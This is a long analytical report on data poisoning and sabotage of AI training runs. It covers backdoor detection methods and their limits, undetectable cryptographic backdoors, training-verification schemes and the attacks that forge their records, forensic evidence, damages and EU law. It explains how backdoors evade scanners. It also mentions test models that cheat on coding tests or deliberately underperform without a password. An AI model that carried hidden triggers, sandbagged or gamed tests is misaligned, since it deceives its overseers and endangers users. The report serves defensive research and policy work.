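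The method relies on the trigger leaving a strong mark. If a poisoner puts a patch on pictures of cats and labels them "dog", the model can match those labels only by using the patch. Suppose that 95 clean pictures have the value 0 along *v* and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean picture scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25, and removing the five highest-scoring pictures removes the poison.

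In Tran, Li and Madry's experiments, the method removed many of the corrupted examples, often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on images containing the trigger was within 1% of that of a clean model. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that more closely resembled the clean images in their category. The researchers specified which category to search and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests, and about half in one.

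Researchers have adapted the method to models that write code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to each label separately, as Tran, Li and Madry did. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) notes that the original method uses only one direction and that later versions, which search several, detect more.

The method is much harder to use on the web text that trains a large language model, because there are no labels to group the documents by and the poison is a tiny share of the whole. In the picture example, the poisoned pictures add about 4.75 to the variance along *v*, enough to make that direction stand out. If the poisoned share were 250 in a billion, they would add about 0.000025, and ordinary differences between documents would hide it. The method is therefore better suited to a labelled dataset from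 a supplier than to a web crawl.

A developer that knows a model has a backdoor can trace it to the training documents that caused it. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares the model's internal features before and after training on poisoned data, and uses the new features to pick out the examples responsible. In a small test, it scored 0.946 on a scale where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. This would help an investigator, but the researchers tested it on a backdoor that they had planted and understood.

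### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a developer has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about one million clean ones. These figures are invented, but few real detectors would do as well.

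| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 | 999,999,750 |

The detector flags about a million documents, of which only 225, or about one in 4,400, are poisoned. At one minute per document, checking them all would take one person more than eight working years. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4.4 million clean documents.

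A developer that only wants a safe model does not need to know which flags were right. It can delete everything the detector flagged, losing 0.1% of its data and leaving 25 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues could not plant their backdoor with 100 poisoned documents. Deletion can still do some harm, because false alarms tend to fall on the same kinds of unusual text, and a developer could remove much of a minority language this way.

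The same result is almost worthless as evidence, because 4,399 of every 4,400 flags are false. Nobody could fairly accuse a website's owner on the basis of one flagged page. An investigator needs more, such as a known trigger in the page or a link between several flagged sites.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, running it on the flagged documents would leave about 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean ones, so about 17% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, two detectors often wrongly flag the same unusual but clean text, so the improvement would be smaller.

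### Checking the training run

Checking code is easier than checking web text, because a developer usually has an official copy for comparison. In minutes, software can hash every installed file and compare the result with the hash of the same file in the official release. According to the former colleagues, ByteDance's team found the altered data-loading code partly by luck, but a routine comparison with a trusted copy would have flagged that file immediately.

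Code can differ from the official release for legitimate reasons. Teams often patch public software themselves, and suppliers sometimes correct it for a particular computer, as HPE did for the first Apertus campaign. The developer therefore needs its own list of approved changes, which should also cover settings files and tests. Comparing hashes won't reveal a harmful line that a contributor put into the official release.

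Developers can check the result of training, rather than the files, by re-running part of it. They load an earlier checkpoint onto machines with freshly installed software and train to the point of a later one, using the same data in the same order and the same random numbers. If nobody interfered, the result should match the later checkpoint. If it doesn't, they can repeat the test on shorter stretches to find where the two runs first differ.

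Rerunning a training segment rarely reproduces the original checkpoint exactly, because processors round off numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. The developer can force the software to do everything in a fixed order, which is slower, or repeat an untampered segment several times to see how much variation is normal. If those repeats differ by no more than 0.01% and the suspect checkpoint differs by 2%, rounding is a poor explanation, though a faulty machine could still be the cause.

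Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so a developer would normally re-run only a sample of it. The second stage of the larger Apertus model took 65 jobs, so repeating an average job would add about 1.5% to that stage's cost. Repeating a job also requires a full checkpoint, and the Apertus team kept too few to repeat most segments reliably.

A re-run can miss two kinds of interference. If the data contains poisoned documents, the second run trains on them too, so the results match. The results also match if a setting is wrong and the developer copies the settings file along with everything else. A re-run would have missed the Apertus team's doubled learning rate. Catching it requires a separate record of the intended settings.

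Comparing machines can narrow the search. In most large runs, many processors hold copies of the same weights. Each works on different text and calculates a gradient, a list of adjustments to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on that text. The processors average their gradients and make the same change. The copies should still be identical after every step, so software can compare their hashes and find any copy that differs. It can also give two machines the same text and compare their gradients.

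A mismatch between copies points to a particular machine, so investigators know which login records to examine. The cause may also be a worn-out chip, since processors occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Running the same code again on different hardware can distinguish tampering from a chip fault. If somebody altered the code on every machine, though, the copies will all match.

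Developers already watch the loss (the average prediction error) and the size of the gradient during training. A sudden jump in either may mean corrupted data, broken code or a learning rate that is too high. Crude sabotage usually shows up quickly in these measurements, as the former ByteDance colleagues say it did, but so do ordinary faults.

Small doses of poison barely affect a model's perplexity on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares this measure in poisoned and clean models. With randomly corrupted data, the increase in perplexity is roughly proportional to the poisoned share raised to some power. That relationship shifts as training continues, so a developer cannot set one threshold for the whole run, and would also need a clean model of the same size and training stage for comparison. Backdoors are even harder to detect this way, because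 a successful one leaves performance on clean text almost unchanged.

### Examining the finished model

Ordinary performance tests are a poor way to find a backdoor. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%. The medical misinformation had wider effects, but NYU Langone, whose researchers led that study, reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks could not identify the poisoned models either.

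Trying prompts at random is not much better. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. Testing a million a second would take about a year. The trading firm Jane Street made a public puzzle of this by training backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant, zxsimon, describes using an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts. The assistant did not find the triggers, even though entrants knew they existed.

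Microsoft published a more systematic method in February 2026. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings. The model often writes out fragments of its training examples, including the trigger, and the scanner collects the pieces of text that recur.

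Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens influence each other strongly but have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The model's output becomes less varied, because it is about to produce what the attacker chose. The output also differs sharply from what the model writes without the trigger. The scanner combines these measurements to rank the candidates.

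Detecting a backdoor does not require finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and in the smallest model they tested, a single token did so about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

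No false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 1% and someone scans a public library of 1,000 models, one of them poisoned. The scanner would probably find the poisoned model and would also flag about ten clean ones. That is a manageable number to investigate, unlike a million documents, and the scanner also supplies a suspected trigger that anyone can test.

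Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only as an online service. The researchers have tried it only on language models, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor. They also assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, and a model might not memorise a few poisoned web pages from the first stage of training as clearly.

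Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. They propose comparing the suspect model with a clean one, which they first train on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal calculations closely match the suspect's. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. They then give both models thousands of varied prompts and look for those on which the two still differ.

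The differences were largest near the trigger. One test model answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts that set this off were 204 standard deviations from the normal level, while related but harmless prompts were about four away. An auditor could therefore learn what subject to investigate without guessing the trigger. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, on a scale where a perfect ranking of the suspicious prompts scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. The researchers had manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

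The same method can bring out behaviour that nobody planted as an attack. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and one that deliberately did badly unless given a password, and they checked Chinese models for political censorship. An unexplained difference is therefore a reason to ask the developer, who may have introduced the behaviour on purpose.

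Finding a trigger may not even require running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights alone and found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models involved were small, with fewer than a billion weights each. But the method found none of the triggers in 16 models from an attacker who had prepared for it. Detection rates measured on unprepared attackers are therefore a best case, and the same caution applies to the other scanners' figures.

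Sometimes the auditor knows what the hidden behaviour would be, such as sending files to a stranger, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger from the behaviour, considering only triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Backdoors are easier to detect once somebody has examples of them in action. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations and predict when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, such a classifier ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with up to 24 billion weights whose developers had built in harmless triggers that switch the language. Because the researchers knew the triggers,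 they could identify internal features that detect them. Such features would help an expert show a court what a trigger does inside the model, but finding them this way requires knowing the trigger first.

Developers can also check a model's answers while people are using it. The NYU team compared statements from poisoned medical models with a database of known medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone's account gives no figure for correct answers that the system wrongly rejected. Checking answers protects patients without anyone having to find the poisoned data, and a sudden rise in rejected answers could be the first sign of poisoning.

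### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A clean result from all these scanners would still not prove that a model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can, in some cases, hide a backdoor that no practical test of the model will reveal. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, that make the model approve it.

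The proof for customers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Web browsers use them to confirm that a website is genuine. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a customer would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible. The method works for any model, but somebody who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

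The proof for customers who can read everything is more surprising. It covers two simple kinds of model whose training begins with a large set of random numbers. The company uses the agreed method and data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Even if the company hands over the weights, the data and the new numbers, the bank cannot detect the tampering.

A fast program that could tell the backdoored models from honest ones could also be used to distinguish truly random numbers from numbers with a hidden pattern, which would solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no fast program can solve. For one of the two kinds of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. So if the problem is as hard as cryptographers think, no such program can exist.

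The result depends mainly on that assumption, which nobody has proved. It also applies only to detectors that finish in a reasonable time. The proof for customers who can read the weights covers models far simpler than a modern chatbot, so it doesn't establish that somebody could hide a backdoor equally well in a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that a signature-type backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

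The saboteur in these proofs is the company that trains the model and controls its random numbers. An outsider who plants false pages on the web has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a poisoner cannot get the same secrecy if the rule for the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

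In Kaneko's experiments on four chatbot models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct, which agrees with the theory. However, the proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger at work, which may be available only after an attack. It also covers only working out the trigger's rule, not noticing the backdoor in the first place.

The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues don't rule out checks on the data or the training process, because they concern only what someone can learn from the trained model. In the case where the bank can read everything, the company still had to break the agreement by choosing its own random numbers. The bank can prevent this by supplying the numbers itself or by having several independent parties generate them together. It can then require a mathematical proof that the company carried out the agreed training,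 or repeat the training on its own machines.

If the bank checks the training by repeating it from random numbers that the company recorded, it will reproduce the backdoor, so it has to confirm that the numbers are the ones it supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that producing a proof of the whole computation takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach works when the company only provides computing power, but is much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the company to design the training.

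In a contract dispute or a prosecution, a bank that supplied its own random numbers and finds different ones in the company's records can show that the company departed from the agreed process, even if nobody ever finds the trigger.

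## Proving who interfered, counting the loss and setting the penalty

A bank that finds the wrong random numbers in its supplier's records knows that somebody did not follow the agreed process, but not who or why. A court will want to know both, and the size of the loss, before it punishes anybody or awards damages.

Suppose a developer is training a model on 512 processors. The error rises and stays high, so the engineers stop the run. They compare the installed software with the official release and find one altered line in the code that loads the data. The processors then sit idle for 72 hours while six engineers look for other changes.

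### What to save first

The engineers will want to reinstall clean software and restart, which would destroy much of the evidence. Switching off a machine erases its memory, and the next job overwrites the memory of the processors. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in AI systems by how quickly it disappears. Processor memory goes first, then logs, then stored weights, and the training data and the history of how the model was made last longest. They advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would prove more.

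The developer should therefore take the affected machines out of the job without switching them off, and copy their memory and disks. It should then save the records that software deletes on a schedule, such as login records, the list of jobs and older checkpoints. The Apertus project's automatic clean-up deleted some of its prepared data, and a developer with a similar system would have to suspend the clean-up at once. The exact version of the dataset, the change history of the code and the approved settings are less urgent, but an expert will need them to repeat the run. The developer should also keep any suspect chips, because nobody can test a chip that the supplier has taken away.

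Data poisoning leaves less time to trace the person responsible before records are deleted. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) notes that the poisoning may have happened weeks or months before anyone sees odd behaviour. If a developer deletes login records after 90 days and discovers a backdoor 120 days after the poisoned file was uploaded, it can no longer use those records to look up who uploaded it.

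If a saboteur deletes the developer's records, other companies may still have copies. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that each stage of building an AI system leaves behind, points out that data brokers and labelling services may hold the same material as the developer, and that a company renting out computers will have contracts and usage logs. The saboteur probably can't delete these companies' records.

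Investigators should hash every copy as they make it and record who handles it afterwards. Since 2017, American federal courts have accepted written certificates that a copy's hash matches the original's, so a witness need not appear to confirm it. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after the investigators copied it, but not who made the file. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction and says that tying a record to a person takes a digital signature. People from outside the affected team should collect the evidence. Former colleagues of ByteDance's intern say he sat in on the search for faults that they blame on him.

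### Who made the change

A prosecutor usually has to prove that something changed, that the defendant changed it, that the defendant meant to, and that the change caused harm. British prosecutors often don't have to prove the harm. A criminal court must have no reasonable doubt about any of the points that must be proved, whereas a civil court only has to find each more likely than not. A company with incomplete records may therefore prefer to sue.

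In the example, the change itself is easy to prove. The file's hash differs from the official one, and a backup from the previous week shows when the two last matched. Proving the change would be much harder if somebody had doubled a learning rate that nobody had recorded.

Login records can show that an engineer's account opened a file, but somebody else may have been using the account. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, had an intern use his identity card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Investigators therefore look for evidence that links the person to the act, such as the computer used to connect, the location of the person's phone, or a draft of the altered line on their laptop.

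An AI agent that works through an engineer's account leaves the same login record as the engineer. Staeves and colleagues think investigators can already use an agent's logs and files to establish what it did, but need new techniques to link its actions to a user's instructions. Giving each agent its own account and saving its instructions would solve part of the problem.

If the harm came through training data, an expert can work back from the model's bad answer to look for the examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested such a method on fine-tuning data in which about 5% of the examples carried a backdoor, and the method identified them almost perfectly. Other tracing methods need the gradients from training, which *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes are missing for models that complete code. Even a perfect trace identifies only a document, so investigators must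 then find out who wrote or altered it. If the document changed after the developer collected it, that suggests an insider altered it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these tracing methods as indicators, not proof, because in large models the methods are approximate and hard for another expert to reproduce. This matters in American courts, where a judge can exclude expert testimony based on an unreliable method. Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and often examining the model itself last.

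### Whether the person meant it

Nobody can tell intent from a model's weights. Developers still find good settings largely by trying many, so a strange property in a model may be deliberate or accidental. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique that can reliably tell the difference.

The evidence has to come from what the person did and said. One odd edit could be an experiment, but that explanation is much less likely if the engineer restored the original line whenever colleagues inspected the machine and altered it again afterwards. Messages can also help, as they did against Wang in Beijing, although his were about private work, not the deletion.

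Ding's case shows that a prosecution can prove the act but fail to prove the required state of mind. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out his seven economic espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, during the period in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. A prosecutor in a sabotage case would be wise to charge an offence that requires only intent to impair the run, and to use motive as supporting evidence.

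### Whether the change caused the harm

The engineer's lawyer will probably say the run would have failed anyway. Training runs often do, because of bugs like those in the Apertus project and unreported chip errors known as silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that a hidden defect may appear only under certain conditions or after long use, so a chip that worked at the start of a run can begin to spoil it later. Such faults are fairly rare, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) warns that even an isolated one can damage a model.

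The timing of a fault can also mislead. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some errors cause a large jump in the training loss and then fade, while others bias later steps and do lasting damage. A defendant could therefore admit that the altered line of code caused the jump but blame a faulty chip for the poor final model.

An expert can test whether the altered code or a bad chip made the error climb by repeating the same stretch of training with the original code and with the altered code, on both the suspect machines and healthy ones. If the error climbs with the altered code on both sets of machines, and never with the original code, a bad chip is a poor explanation. A chip that fails only occasionally takes more repeats to detect. If it spoils one stretch in ten, ten repeats have a 35% chance of missing the fault, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. The test requires the checkpoint,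 the data in its original order and the machines.

### Records that an outsider can check

A judge may distrust tests that the developer ran on its own behalf. A customer who paid another company to train a model may have no records. Researchers have proposed several ways for an outsider to check a training run.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) aimed to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints and a list of the examples used at each step. A verifier, like the developer, can then re-run part of the training from a checkpoint, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the next one. Because the check allows for rounding differences, a false record may pass.

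Attacks on proof-of-learning followed within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack that requires the cheat to be able to modify the dataset, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes records that pass verification although they contain steps no honest run could produce. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a model could therefore seem both to have trained on an example and not to have. A supplier accused of poisoning could then give the court a record that omits the poisoned documents.

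*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme for checking which data a model was trained on. The developer hashes every training example and uses the hashes to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example changes the whole order, so a dishonest developer cannot secretly swap one dataset for another afterwards. The paper also reports that a model briefly predicts text it has just been trained on better than text it has never seen. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it.

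This catches a developer who lists data it never used, but the verifier cannot test whether the model has memorised documents that nobody declared. Repeating a stretch of training can expose undeclared documents. In a test on a model with 124 million weights, the researchers secretly added 5% extra data, all computer code, to one of 18 stretches, and the repeat gave visibly different weights. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. The verifier must also see the developer's confidential data and own similar hardware, and the scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

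In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every step and rerun about 1% of the steps while training continues. They detected added, swapped and missing data almost every time at the levels known to make poisoning work, though they spread the changes evenly through the run. Their practical version assumes that the developer cannot break into or imitate the disguised checking program.

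A customer can also ask for random checks afterwards. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the supplier seals its records before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. If the auditor picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of including an altered one is 5% if the supplier altered one step, 23% if it altered five and 41% if it altered ten.

Two other approaches offer more certainty but are much more demanding. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with software that rounds every number the same way on any machine, so anyone can repeat a step and get exactly the same result. They work for Gensyn, which owns the software. The second approach, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a supplier prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation, without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that producing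 such a proof for one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, although anyone can check it in seconds.

| Method | Extra cost to the trainer or verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: memory tests | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus any repeats | Misses small additions |
| Liu and Sharma: fingerprints at every step | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory, for 2 billion weights | Relies on a program the trainer might break |
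| *ReplayAudit*: sealed records and random repeats | Grows with the number of steps repeated | Often misses a single altered step |
| Donaghy and colleagues: identical arithmetic everywhere | About five times the cost of ordinary training | Very slow, and relies on proprietary software |
| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*: zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times the fine-tuning step itself | Impractical for a large run |

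All these methods check only that the training followed the record, so they would not detect a poisoned file that the supplier openly listed. A developer's own re-run would miss it too. The record would still help the court by showing that the supplier used that exact file.

### Counting the loss

The basic sum for the example is short.

| Item | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Idle processors | 512 processors × 72 hours × $2.50 | $92,160 |
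| Investigation and repair | 6 engineers × 40 hours × $120 | $28,800 |
| Total | | $120,960 |

That is far above the $5,000 threshold in American federal law, but the exact figure still affects the sentence and the compensation. The engineer's lawyer will dispute both lines. If the developer rents the processors, the $2.50 appears on a bill. If it owns them, it would have paid for them anyway, and the loss is the useful work they could have done in those 72 hours. Time normally lost to ordinary failures must also be subtracted. If that is a tenth of the time in such runs, the first line falls by $9,216.

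The engineers' time counts towards the American threshold, but compensation ordered in a criminal case may not cover all of it. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal restitution law did not cover the cost of a private investigation that the victim had chosen to carry out. A developer should therefore record hours spent on repairs separately from hours spent looking for the culprit.

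Retraining can cost more than the delay. If somebody altered the code 48 hours before the engineers noticed, the developer must repeat those 48 hours from an earlier checkpoint, which adds $61,440 and brings the total to $182,400. A backdoor discovered after release could cost far more, since repeating the 2 million processor-hours of the Apertus 1.5 pretraining would cost $5 million at the same hourly price. The defence would ask whether the developer could have gone back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning instead of repeating the whole run.

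A claim for lost advantage is weaker. The developer may say that a rival released its model first and took the customers, but it would have to show that losing three days caused this. American computer-crime law counts revenue lost through an interruption of service, but a model that is not yet on sale provides no service to interrupt. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan and won 500,000.

People who use the model may suffer the most harm, and they have the hardest time proving what caused it. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 100 patients in every 10,000, and poisoning raises this to 130. The poisoning accounts for about 30 of the 130 cases, so the chance that it harmed any particular patient is 23%. If a civil court requires each patient to show that the poisoning more likely than not caused the harm, it could reject all 130 claims. If the number rose to 250 instead, the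 chance would be 60% and every claim might succeed, including those of the 100 patients whom the model would have misled anyway. A public prosecution or a fine based on the total harm avoids this problem.

### What the penalty adds

Prison sentences for insiders vary widely. Townsend's *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (October 2026) reports a 32-month sentence for an engineer in New Jersey who deleted administrators' accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare his employer's servers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year, above the standard range of zero to six months, and must pay more than $189,000. In Beijing, Wang was sentenced to almost six years for deleting files.

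Damages compensate the victim, but few employees could pay $5 million. Dismissal is quick and needs no court, but it may not hold a person back for long. ByteDance's former intern had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up within about two years. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the most useful remedy while the harm continues. It can bar a former employee from the company's systems or make a supplier hand over its records. But a supplier who also faces prosecution may refuse to reveal a trigger, because people generally do not have to incriminate themselves.

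Economists compare how well these penalties deter by multiplying the chance of being caught, the chance that a court then holds the person liable, and the size of the penalty. The *ReplayAudit* example gives a rough figure of 5% for the first, based on the chance of finding one altered step. Suppose courts convict 40% of the people caught and send them to prison for two years.

| Change | Chance of being caught | Chance of conviction | Sentence | Expected sentence |
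|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 24 months | 0.48 months |
| Double the sentence | 5% | 40% | 48 months | 0.96 months |
| Double the conviction rate | 5% | 80% | 24 months | 0.96 months |
| Check 40 steps instead of 10 | 20% | 40% | 24 months | 1.92 months |

In this calculation, each extra year in the sentence adds only about a week to the saboteur's expected punishment. A legislature would have to raise the sentence to eight years to match the effect of the additional checks. The calculation slightly overstates the effect of the checks, since finding an altered step does not always identify the person who altered it. But people also seem to care less about the length of a sentence than the formula assumes. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that severe punishment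 does.

By the same calculation, the engineer can expect to lose more from dismissal than from damages. With a 5% chance of being caught and a 40% chance of then losing in court, the expected bill for $120,960 in damages is about $2,400. If the employer dismisses nine out of ten people it catches, and a dismissed engineer goes six months without pay at $120 an hour, the expected loss of pay is about $5,600. Neither figure will stop somebody who acts in anger, as Michael Thomas seems to have done after his friend lost his job. Companies that keep sabotage quiet also weaken the deterrent for everyone else by lowering the chance of liability.

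### Anonymous and foreign offenders

Somebody who buys an expired domain or posts a poisoned file may leave only a false name. In the United States, the victim can sue the unknown person as "John Doe" and subpoena records from the domain seller, the web host or the payment company. This may not identify the person if those companies are abroad, or if the buyer paid in cryptocurrency through a stolen account.

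Access to evidence is usually governed by the law of the country where it is held. A Swiss computing centre, an Indian labelling company and an American cloud provider could all hold part of the record of one training run. The Budapest Convention lets the police in one member country ask another to have data saved quickly, for at least 60 days, while they prepare a formal request to see it. The formal request can take many months. American investigators can get data faster from American companies, which must hand over data under their control even if they store it in another country. American courts can accept a foreign company's business records if somebody there certifies how the company made and kept them.

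Finding the person responsible does not guarantee a trial. Countries usually extradite someone only if the act is a crime in both countries, and laws on poisoning training data differ. A supplier who hides a trigger in its labels has probably broken British law, but may not have committed an offence in Germany. China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens.

If the chance of conviction is close to zero, the expected sentence is too, however long the maximum. Governments can still freeze the offender's assets abroad and publish criminal charges, which makes it risky for the person to travel to any country that would extradite them.

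## Preventing interference through developers' duties and technical safeguards

When the person responsible for interference is anonymous or lives in a country that won't extradite them, the developer is often the only party a government can reach. The European Union and California have passed laws on how developers protect their models, and American and British agencies have published voluntary advice. The laws cover only some training runs.

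### Europe's rule on poisoned training data

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal rule on poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change the systems' use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training.

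Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products that may contain high-risk AI. Software for screening job applicants is covered even if a small company sells it, while a general chatbot usually isn't, however many people use it.

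The sentence on poisoning refers to "attacks" without saying who carries them out, so it can be read to cover insiders such as the engineer Wang, although the phrase "third parties" might seem to exclude them. This broader reading makes more sense, because a poisoned medical system endangers patients whoever poisoned it, but a company facing a fine would argue for the narrower one.

The rule is also hard to meet for a manufacturer that builds its product on somebody else's model. The manufacturer must guard against poisoning in a component it may be unable to inspect, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. The words "where appropriate" presumably mean that reasonable precautions are enough.

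The Act covers accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, but machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that they study unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an adversary caused them. A developer that finds thousands of wrong labels may not know for weeks whether someone tampered with them, and therefore which paragraph applies.

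Article 15(5) does not apply yet, so nobody has enforced it. Parliament and the member states postponed it in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. National authorities will do most of the enforcement and will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

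### The European code for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses this risk. Developers of these models must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do this, but developers may choose another. Meta declined to sign the code.

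The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects signatories to adopt at least the state of the art in most cases. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) lists measures to guard against network intruders and insider threats and to protect the weights of unreleased models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the aim is to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

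These measures are mainly meant to prevent copying. Keeping intruders away from the weights also stops them from changing the weights, but even perfect protection would not stop a developer from training on a poisoned web page. ALLAI does list filtering and cleaning the training data among several ways to reduce a risk that the developer has judged unacceptable.

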